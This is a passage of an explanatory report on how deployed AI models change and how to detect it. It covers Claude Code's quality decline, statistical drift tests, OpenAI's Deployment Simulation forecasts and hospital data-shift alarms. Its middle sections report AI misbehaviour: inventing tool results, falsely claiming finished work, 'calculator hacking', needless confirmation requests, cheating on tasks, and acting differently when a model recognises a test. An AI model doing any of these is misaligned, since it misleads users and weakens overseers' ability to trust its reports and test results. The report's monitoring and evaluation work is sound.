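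The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning with each new request so that the model can use it in later steps. Anthropic's servers keep a temporary copy of the conversation, called a cache, to avoid processing the same text again, and they discard it after a period of inactivity. When a user came back after more than an hour, the servers would have to process the whole conversation again anyway, so Anthropic decided to clear the old reasoning at that point. The bug made Claude Code clear it at every later turn as well, keeping only the latest block. The model went on editing files without a record of why it had made its earlier edits, and it seemed forgetful and repetitive to users. Anthropic believes the bug also made people reach their usage limits sooner, because each deletion forced the servers to process text again.

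The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug caused problems only in sessions left idle for over an hour, which few tests would include. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how the tool displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tried the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

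The third change accompanied the release of Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls (the steps in which it opens a file or runs a command) and to 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic used a broader set of evaluations to measure the effect of removing each of several lines from the prompt. One of these evaluations showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

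A loss that small is easy to miss. If a model solves about half its tasks and a tester compares two separate runs of 500 tasks each, the margin of error on the difference is about six percentage points. Reducing the margin to three points takes more than 2,000 tasks per run.

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Because the changes reached different users at different times, the tool seemed to be getting worse in no consistent way. The company says specific, reproducible examples from users made the diagnosis possible. Some of these users were angry by then. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Many users suspected the company was saving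 computing power. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models.

Nolan also reports that the head of the security firm TrustedSec put the fall in Claude's code quality at 47%. This figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 3%, which covers only the brevity instruction. Anthropic gives no figure for the other two changes.

Anthropic now sets the default effort to high or above. It said that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code, and that it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. Changes that might reduce intelligence will reach users gradually, after a waiting period. One user quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) thought it deceptive to change the system prompt after publishing benchmark results obtained with an older one, and asked Anthropic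 to at least tell customers when it does so.

### An audit of 6,852 sessions

Some of the complaints came with data. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports that the director, Stella Laurenzo, filed a complaint about Claude Code on GitHub. The full analysis, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, posted by benvanik (2026), covers 234,760 tool calls in 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April. Claude wrote the report from the developer's logs, so the analysis is independent of Anthropic but not of its product.

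| | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The model had started editing code without reading it first. A programmer who did this would break things, and the developer interrupted the model far more often. A customer could plot these measures every week from its own logs, because none of them requires anyone to judge whether the code was correct.

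The dates of Anthropic's three causes fit the reported symptoms badly, although InfoQ writes that the causes and symptoms align closely. More than four-fifths of the fall in files read per edit had happened by the middle period, which was almost over when Anthropic lowered the default effort on 4 March. The caching bug came three weeks later, and the brevity instruction came after the last session in the audit. Most of the fall in the amount of reasoning also came before 4 March. The report estimates this amount from the length of a signature attached to each block of reasoning, which closely tracks the length of the reasoning. The median estimate fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February, and was about 600 after 12 March. The caching bug may have contributed at the end, since interruptions rose to 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls after 23 March.

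The report's author blames a change that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny on the forum Hacker News, replied that this change affected only the display. He also pointed to an earlier change, adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason. Anthropic had introduced it on 9 February with the launch of Opus 4.6. After reading five transcripts from another user, Cherny found that the model had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, even though the effort setting was high throughout. Adaptive thinking is not among the three causes that Anthropic later listed, but its date fits the audit better than the dates of those three. However, the report's author says that the problem persisted with adaptive thinking switched off and effort at the maximum.

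The developer's own work had changed too. In February, one to three sessions ran at a time on two parts of one system. In March there were often more than ten, spread over ten projects, and requests to the model rose from 1,498 to 119,341. Different tasks may need different amounts of reading. The baseline is also small, with about 1,200 edits in the first period compared with some 15,000 in the third. The report also describes a script that detected when the model tried to stop work early or deny responsibility for a fault. It fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but this striking difference means very little because the developer wrote the script in response to that behaviour, so it was unlikely to have fired earlier.

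The audit is good evidence that this developer's sessions got much worse, but it cannot separate the effects of a new model, new defaults and new work. To separate these effects, a customer has to send the same requests before and after a change.

### Comparing two samples of text

*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares texts that a model wrote at two different times. The customer sends a fixed set of prompts, such as requests for fictional restaurant reviews, and collects thousands of replies. A program then measures some feature of each reply, such as its word count, how positive it sounds, or how predictable its wording is to GPT-2, an older language model. Later, the customer repeats this and checks whether the feature's distribution has changed.

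The check is a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Let F₁(x) be the share of texts in the first sample with a value of x or less, and F₂(x) the same share in the second sample. The statistic is the largest gap between the two at any x:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

If 40% of the old replies had at most 100 words and 55% of the new ones do, D is at least 0.15. With n texts in each sample, chance alone produces a D above roughly 1.36 × √(2/n) only 5% of the time. A customer who tests many features has to set a stricter limit, because D for at least one of them will often exceed this value by chance.

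Dima and colleagues compared two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and its successor gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, by how predictable their wording was. The difference between them, D, was 0.365, so a complete swap would show up with fewer than 100 texts from each. They also tested mixtures, since a vendor may switch models while a customer is still collecting replies. With 22,000 texts in each sample, the test detected shifts of four or five percentage points in the share written by the other model but missed shifts of one point. If a share s of the texts comes from the new model, D is about s × 0.365. At this sample size, D must reach 0.013 for the test to detect a shift, so s has to be at least 3.5%.

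These models are old, and OpenAI has retired most of them. Two successive versions of a current model may write more alike, which would make D smaller, and the customer would then need more text.

### Tracking the probabilities of one token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. These numbers contain much more information than the chosen token, because they can change slightly while the token stays the same.

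Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the log probabilities. They repeat this several times, because the numbers fluctuate with the other requests that the server is handling. To compare two periods, they average the values for each token in each period and calculate

S = (1/k) × Σ |a₁ᵢ − a₂ᵢ|

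where k is the number of different tokens returned, and a₁ᵢ and a₂ᵢ are the averages for token i in the first and second period. Suppose there are three tokens, with averages of −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 at first and −0.6, −1.1 and −3.4 later. The differences are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, so S is 0.2.

They use a permutation test to check whether 0.2 is more than ordinary fluctuation. They pool the replies from both periods, then repeatedly split them into two random groups and recalculate S. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give an S as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

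The researchers tried the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. Its AUROC for telling altered versions from original ones was 0.92, compared with 0.88 for a test that uses 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and 0.67 for one that uses 25 prompts and compares the longer replies they produce. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning, in which the model trains on one extra example. It was less effective at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights far less.

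They then queried 189 live endpoints (addresses at which a provider offers a particular model) every hour for more than four months. To limit false alarms, they counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three of the changes affected models with openly published weights, which customers might expect to stay the same. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

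None of the providers the researchers contacted confirmed a change. Two did not answer, and two said they could not share details, though one added that it makes changes regularly. The method also depends on vendors to return log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, do so. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for its GPT-4.1 models on that gateway, which ruled out one-token requests to them.

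### Prompts with two equally likely answers

In February 2026, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, largely the same research group, presented a cheap test that needs only ordinary text. It relies on temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick the most probable token. But for some prompts, which the researchers call border inputs, two tokens are almost tied as the most probable, and tiny numerical differences on the server decide between them. Even a slight change to the model's weights is likely to break the tie, after which the model picks the same token every time.

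To find them, the customer sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. The customer then sends five of these prompts 50 times each to record how often each answer comes up. From then on, each check takes three replies per prompt, or 15 tokens. The statistic is the total variation distance, averaged over the five prompts:

TV = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

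pᵢ is token i's share of the reference replies, and qᵢ is its share of the new ones. If two tokens each made up half of the reference replies and only one of them appears in the new replies, TV is 0.5.

Even with only three replies per prompt, the average TV over five prompts is unlikely to reach 0.5 by chance. With an unbroken tie, all three replies are the same a quarter of the time, which also gives a TV of 0.5. The average reaches 0.5 by chance only if this happens with all five prompts at once, and the probability of that is (1/4)⁵, or about one in 1,000. The researchers also required the average to stay below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four.

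| | Text samples | Token probabilities | Border inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the vendor must provide | Text | Log probabilities | Text at temperature zero |
| Output per check | Thousands of texts | 1 token | 15 tokens |
| Cost at GPT-4.1 prices | About $15 for 4,400 texts | $0.14 a year, hourly | $2.20 a year, hourly |
| Smallest change detected | 4 in 100 texts from another model | One fine-tuning step | One fine-tuning step (AUROC 0.87) |
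| Suspected changes on live services | Not tried | 37 on 189 endpoints in over four months | 8 on 53 endpoints in 23 days |

The cost of the text samples is estimated from the length of the replies that Dima and colleagues collected. After border inputs, the next best text-only method cost $67 a year and was slightly less accurate.

The eight changes on 53 endpoints amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study. The newer test may be more sensitive, but the researchers monitored only cheap endpoints, whose providers may change models more often. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of the eight changes. On 29 January, the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different, larger one. The method fails on some services. The researchers found border inputs on only 78% of 131 endpoints, and two others hid the model's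 reasoning, so its first token was not visible.

### Would these tests have caught the incidents?

OpenAI's April update changed the weights by far more than one training step, so either of the two cheap tests would almost certainly have detected it if run on the model inside ChatGPT. But the tests run on an API, where vendors usually offer fixed versions that don't change when the chatbot does, and a customer who monitored one of those would not have detected the update.

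An alarm would also have revealed little about flattery, because OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year and each would probably have set it off. A text sample could have revealed more with the right prompts. Requests for restaurant reviews are unlikely to elicit flattery, but a customer could send the model 50 bad business plans every week and measure how much it praises them.

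A probe of the API would have missed all three changes to Claude Code. Anthropic says that the API was not affected. Claude Code sent the effort setting, the order to clear old reasoning and the brevity instruction to the model with its requests, so a customer whose own program sent the letter "x" would not have sent any of them.

The customer would therefore have to test through the product, and each fault would need a different test. A customer who stayed on Opus 4.6 would probably have detected the brevity instruction within a day by measuring the length of replies. One who moved to Opus 4.7 on the day of its release would have thought a change in style was normal. The caching bug would have appeared only if the test script paused for over an hour mid-task and then resumed.

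MarginLab, an outside group, does test through the product, running Claude Code every day on 50 programming tasks from the SWE-Bench-Pro benchmark. In January 2026, *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*, a Hacker News post by qwesr123, reported a statistically significant drop of about 4% over a month. Thariq, an engineer on the Claude Code team, replied that Anthropic had introduced a fault in the tool on 26 January and removed it on 28 January. That fault can't explain much of the drop, because it would have had to lower the pass rate by about 60 points for two days to bring the monthly average down by four. A co-author of the original SWE-bench benchmark said in the same discussion that 50 tasks once a day are too few, and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day.

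MarginLab's thresholds support the objection. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change has to be about 13.8 points to count as significant with one day's 50 tasks, 4.8 points with 350 tasks and 2.3 points with 1,400. The brevity instruction was in place for four days, or 200 tasks, for which the threshold would be about seven points, so a drop of 3% would have gone unnoticed. The lower reasoning effort lasted almost five weeks, long enough for the benchmark to detect a loss of two or three points if MarginLab used the default setting.

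The cheap tests have the opposite weakness, because they also detect harmless changes. In one of the 37 cases found with token probabilities, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because the provider made a superficial change to how it converts numbers into text. Together AI's replacement model may have been better for many customers but worse for those who had tuned their prompts to the old one. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues suggest using their test to trigger a closer investigation. For a customer, that would mean keeping the tasks from its original acceptance test and rerunning them, through the product its staff use, after each alarm and each announced release. If the vendor logs its releases, the customer can also measure how much the results change from one release to the next.

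## OpenAI's attempt to predict live behaviour before release

OpenAI's tests of the flattering GPT-4o update could not show how often users would meet a bad reply. In June 2026 the company published Deployment Simulation, a method intended to estimate this. OpenAI puts an unreleased model into conversations that people have already had with the current one, counts the bad replies and uses the count as a forecast. After the release, it counts bad replies in live traffic in the same way. Both figures are in the same unit, so the gap between them is easy to measure.

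### How the simulation works

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes the procedure. Before replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4, for example, OpenAI would take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2 and automatically remove identifying information. It would then pick a user message in each conversation, delete everything after it and have GPT-5.4 write the next reply.

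An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. For each kind on the list, the researchers then settle the instructions for a grader, another AI model (here GPT-5 Thinking) that decides whether each new reply shows that misbehaviour. The forecast is the share of replies the grader flags. After the release, the same grader applies the same instructions to GPT-5.4's live replies.

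The list had 20 entries. Eleven were kinds of content OpenAI prohibits, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026: 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, the coding tool Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so an organisation that uses the models in one of these ways can't assume that the forecasts apply to its use.

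For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers made their predictions in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered their predictions in advance so that they could not adjust them to fit the results. They filed a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed a revised set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. The published GPT-5.4 figures come from this revised set, so the team made those predictions blind, but after the release.

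### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues measure accuracy by multiplicative error, which is the larger of two rates divided by the smaller:

error = max(predicted / observed, observed / predicted)

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error across all the predictions was 1.5 times. An error of that size could mean a forecast of 10 bad replies per 100,000 and an observed rate of 15, or the reverse. A ratio suits these data because the live rates for GPT-5.4 ran from about 2 to more than 300 per 100,000, and a miss of five matters far more at the lower end.

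The table shows seven of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in bad replies per 100,000. The last column gives the error OpenAI would have made by assuming GPT-5.4 would give bad replies at the same rate as GPT-5.2.

| | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live | Error of forecast | Error if assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 | 1.04 | 3.2 |
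| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 | 21 | 3.2 |

In the top row, false statements about tools became three times as common with the new model, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. But assuming that rates would not change was more accurate than the simulation in nine of the 20 categories, and the median error of that assumption, calculated from the published rates, was also about 1.5 times. The results did not support the researchers' prediction that the simulation would be more accurate overall.

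The simulation did better on large changes, which matter more. It was closer than the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine steadier ones. This is partly inevitable, because assuming no change has to work badly where the change is large. Nobody knows before a release which categories will be steady.

The direction of the errors should worry a buyer more than their size. The GPT-5.4 forecast was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in nine categories, and it was too low in all nine.

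### Predicting whether a problem will grow or shrink

Knowing whether a problem will become more or less common may be enough to decide whether to release a model. OpenAI already had a test for this, a set of hard prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time and the hard prompts 54%.

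These percentages represent 12 correct predictions out of 13 for the simulation and 7 out of 13 for the hard prompts, pooled over three releases. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were in one category, support for extremism, where every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on the prompts, so the test could not predict any change. Without that category, the simulation was right nine times out of ten and the hard prompts seven. Over all 27 comparisons, including those where the live rate hardly moved, the simulation was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16. The simulation is probably the better guide, but the evidence for a large advantage is weak.

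The simulation is also more practical, because one random sample of conversations serves for every category. The hard prompts covered only nine kinds of prohibited content and no forms of dishonesty. When Williams and colleagues included all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of large changes 84% of the time.

### Why some forecasts failed

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the live one, or because people have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. To separate the two causes, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own live traffic. Let A be the rate of bad replies when GPT-5.4 replays GPT-5.2's conversations, B the rate when it replays its own, and L its live rate. Then:

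L / A = (L / B) × (B / A)

L / B compares the same model on the same kind of conversation, so any difference from 1 comes from the simulated environment. B / A keeps the model and environment the same and changes only the conversations. If the simulated environment halves the rate of some misbehaviour and the older conversations double it, the forecast will be correct by accident.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment. If the environment had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was the software they used to run the model, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT. OpenAI has since fixed this.

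The forecast that was off by a factor of 21 concerned calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum and acts as if it had run a search. This behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers' audit later found it in simulated GPT-5.1 replies, so OpenAI could have known about it before the release. It was the only new kind of misbehaviour the researchers know of in ChatGPT during the period, and it was fairly common, so finding it is only weak evidence that the audit would detect rarer problems.

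For GPT-5.4, the simulation pointed to a steep fall in calculator hacking. The live rate tripled.

Rates of misbehaviour also changed while a model was in service. In the typical category, they varied more over that time than from one model to the next, although system prompt updates may explain some of this. The live check of GPT-5.4 covered only days 7 to 21 after its release, so it measured something close to the day-one gap and very little later drift.

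### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. OpenAI has acknowledged in its alignment research that this awareness has already influenced some test results.

Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classify complete exchanges as tests or real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the exchanges from traditional tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". It also classified 5.4% of live conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. Many of the live conversations classified this way came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

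A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for remarks about oversight. Such remarks appeared in 0.12% of live conversations and in 62% to 76% of tests designed to provoke misconduct. The rate in replayed conversations was again close to the live rate.

In these comparisons, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model continuing an older model's conversations might detect that it didn't write the earlier replies. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are somewhat reassuring. In replays of GPT-5.2's conversations, GPT-5.4 mentioned being in a test in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 in live use.

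Models can look less safe in tests than they are in use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) tested how six models, acting as agents, responded to warnings and restrictions. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable live situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse. A model may therefore fail a safety test because it has misread what the tester wants.

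A small experiment on a newer model suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1 the figures were 57% and 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added sentence also gives a clue to what the benchmark measures, so the result may not contradict Hsu and Arnesen's.

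In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

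### What the simulation can miss

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. On a service that handles 100 million messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen 500 times a day. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of containing an example. OpenAI therefore still looks for rare and serious harm with hard prompts and with people who deliberately try to provoke failures.

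The new model also writes only one reply, in a conversation that the previous model has shaped, and the user never responds to that reply. If the new model would have flattered the user from the first message, the simulation shows only how it continues after the previous model's less flattering answers. Early experiments with several simulated turns did not noticeably improve the estimates, so using only one reply may matter less than one would expect for the 20 categories in the study.

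People may also start to use a new model differently, particularly if it can do things that the old one could not. The study covered successive versions of one series of models, and Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show how well the method would work if a model's abilities changed suddenly. They sampled conversations from a long period of the previous model's use, and now think the most recent conversations might have been a better choice.

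Tools are harder to simulate than conversation. A coding agent may call hundreds of them in one task, and OpenAI can't let an unreleased model edit live files or send real requests. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 of its own employees' Codex sessions. The simulating model could look up the original session, a copy of the code from the time of the session, and a database of earlier tool responses. It also had read-only access to network services.

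To test the simulation's realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. Without the extra information, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With it, the figure rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing. But GPT-5.4 had also produced the simulated responses, and a stronger model might notice differences that GPT-5.4 does not. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the live sessions. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more in most categories, but the study does not compare that forecast with GPT-5.5's live sessions.

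Comparing a forecast with live measurements cannot reveal errors that the grader makes both before and after release. Suppose a model fabricates facts in 200 of every 100,000 replies, in the simulation and in live use, and the grader catches half of them. The forecast and the live measurement are both 100 per 100,000, so the multiplicative error is 1, which indicates a perfect forecast, although the true rate is twice as high. The grader relies on reading the model's reasoning to detect many kinds of dishonesty. If future models reason less openly, it could miss more cases before and after release.

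### A version for outsiders

Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether outsiders could use a public collection, WildChat, instead. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, when its creators offered free access to two older OpenAI models to people who agreed to have their conversations published. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models write the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in live traffic.

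The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. This is imprecise, but the rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, so an outsider could still tell common failures from very rare ones. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often in these old conversations as it did in live use. In a similar test with three of the models, Williams and colleagues found that forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

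The collection is weakest where models use tools or work through longer tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for six categories connected with tool use or longer tasks as for the others. That is hard to reconcile with the average of about three, unless a few very large errors dominate the comparison. But the weakness matters because the six categories include the four most common problems in GPT-5.4's live traffic: fabricated facts, false claims of finished work, concealed uncertainty and false statements about tools.

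Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld it from the grader, the average error for the dishonesty categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but forecasts of how often the model concealed uncertainty became much worse.

They also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply contained anything misaligned. For the 11 models that also appear in an earlier ranking based on Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll admit that an OpenAI grader might favour OpenAI's models. They repeated the comparison with a different grader and got almost the same order, but that grader was also an OpenAI model.

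### What an operator could do with its own logs

An operator that keeps records of its chatbot's conversations has a sample of its own use, which the vendor and outside auditors may lack. For example, a housing association whose chatbot answers tenants' questions can run a small Deployment Simulation before switching to a new version, if the vendor offers both versions for a few weeks. It would first need to confirm that it may use tenants' conversations for this purpose, and to remove their names and addresses.

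The association should first replay recent conversations with the chatbot version it already has. The rate of bad replies should match the rate in the original logs. If it doesn't, the replay differs from live use, perhaps because the chatbot is searching this month's tenancy rules to answer last winter's questions. This trial run takes little effort and tests for the kind of fault that caused OpenAI's largest errors.

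Then it can replay the same conversations with the new version. With 5,000 conversations and a failure in 1% of replies, the old version would produce about 50 failures. If the new one fails 1.5 times as often, it would produce about 75. The margin of error on the difference is about 22, so the sample is only just large enough to detect the increase. It is too small for rarer failures. By the rule of three, even 5,000 replies without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of one in 1,700.

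Staff also need to check the grader. Suppose it flags 50 of the 5,000 replies, all correctly, and staff read 200 of those it passed and find four failures. That suggests the grader missed about 100, so the total would be around 150, three times the grader's count. The association can also define its own failures, including ones a vendor is unlikely to list, such as quoting the wrong notice period.

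In an account of its work on long-running agents, OpenAI says it turned observed failures into new tests, and that improving the results on these led to safer behaviour in use. The association could likewise build a separate test from past complaints, by keeping every conversation that went wrong and replaying it with each new version. It should not mix these conversations with the random sample, because a collection of known failures can't show how often failures happen.

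Before switching, the association writes down the rate it expects. It then grades a random sample of live replies in the first weeks and again every few months. If the first live rate is far from the forecast, the association should look for differences between the replay and live use. If the first rate is close to the forecast but a later one is not, something has changed since the switch, such as the tenants' questions, the association's documents or the model.

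## Detecting harmful data shifts in seven hospitals

A hospital that uses AI to predict deaths can't tell whether the predictions have become less accurate until it knows which patients died and which recovered. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) built an alarm meant to give earlier warning, which they describe in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*. It compares new patients with past ones without needing to know what happened to the new ones.

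The researchers used the records of 143,049 adults who had spent at least a day on the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals between January 2010 and August 2020. Their AI is a neural network that estimates, every 24 hours, the risk that a patient will die in hospital within the next two weeks. It uses 91 items from the record, including laboratory results, blood transfusions and imaging reports. The researchers trained it on patients from 2010 to 2018 and simulated its use on patients from 2019 and 2020, so no doctor acted on its predictions. Its AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.87 across the five diagnostic groups for which they give figures, and was lowest for a group made up mostly of palliative care patients.

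### How the alarm works without outcomes

The alarm uses a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same population. A hospital can run this test on a model's inputs or outputs. Subasri and colleagues tried several versions on records they had artificially altered, and the best one used outputs, comparing the model's predicted risks for new patients with those for earlier patients.

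The measure of difference is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It starts from a similarity score for any two cases, which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. Then:

MMD² = (average similarity of two old cases) + (average similarity of two new cases) − 2 × (average similarity of an old case and a new one)

If the new patients resemble the old ones, all three averages are about the same and MMD² is near zero. If the average similarity is 0.8 within each set but only 0.6 between them, MMD² is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.4. A permutation test, like the one for language models' token probabilities, can estimate how often chance alone would produce a value at least that large.

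In the simulation, the researchers ran the test every day for 18 months on the patients of the previous 14 days. With the usual 5% significance threshold, 550 daily tests would give about 27 false alarms even if nothing had changed. The researchers got their best results with a 1% threshold, which would give five or six. These false alarms would tend to come in clusters because each 14-day window shares most of its patients with the next.

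### Which shifts reduced accuracy

The researchers also used the records to simulate changes a hospital might go through. They trained a model on one group of patients, applied it to another, and checked whether the alarm detected a difference.

| Change | Detected by the alarm? |
|---|---|
| From both sexes to men or women only | No |
| To patients under 65 | Yes, more strongly for younger groups |
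| To patients from nursing homes or other acute hospitals | Yes |
| From community to academic hospitals | Yes |
| From academic to community hospitals | No |
| To a more sensitive troponin test (for heart damage) | No |
| To a different number of BNP tests (for heart failure) or D-dimer tests (for blood clots) | Yes |
| From the years before COVID-19 to the pandemic | Only in April 2020 |

Subasri and colleagues report that the shifts the alarm detected reduced the AUROC, the AUPRC or both. The AUPRC averages the PPV over all levels of sensitivity, so, unlike the AUROC, it depends on how common deaths are.

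AUROC and AUPRC can move in opposite directions. When a model trained at community hospitals was applied at academic ones, its AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over. For younger patients, its AUROC rose by 0.07 but its AUPRC fell by 0.26. The model ranked them better, but a larger share of its alerts about them would have been wrong, possibly because fewer of them died.

A hospital manager would probably have expected trouble from the new troponin test, which two of the hospitals introduced in 2015, but it caused no detectable shift. The harmful change was in how many BNP and D-dimer tests one hospital did. After these shifts, the AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. After the BNP shift, it fell by 0.26 for those with diseases of the nervous system. (The paper is inconsistent about which of the two tests changed in 2015 and which around 2018.)

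The falls in individual diagnostic groups are less certain than they look. The researchers estimated the uncertainty by training the model five times from different random starting points, which doesn't show how much the results would vary with other patients. They also examined many groups, so chance probably accounts for part of the largest falls.

The researchers found no shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier years, but using 14-day windows, they found one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. A hospital that tested only once a year could have missed it.

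### Updating the model after an alarm

The researchers then used the alarm to decide when to retrain the model on recent patients. This worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. They also report that it worked better than a locked model, which is never updated, but the size of that gain is hard to believe.

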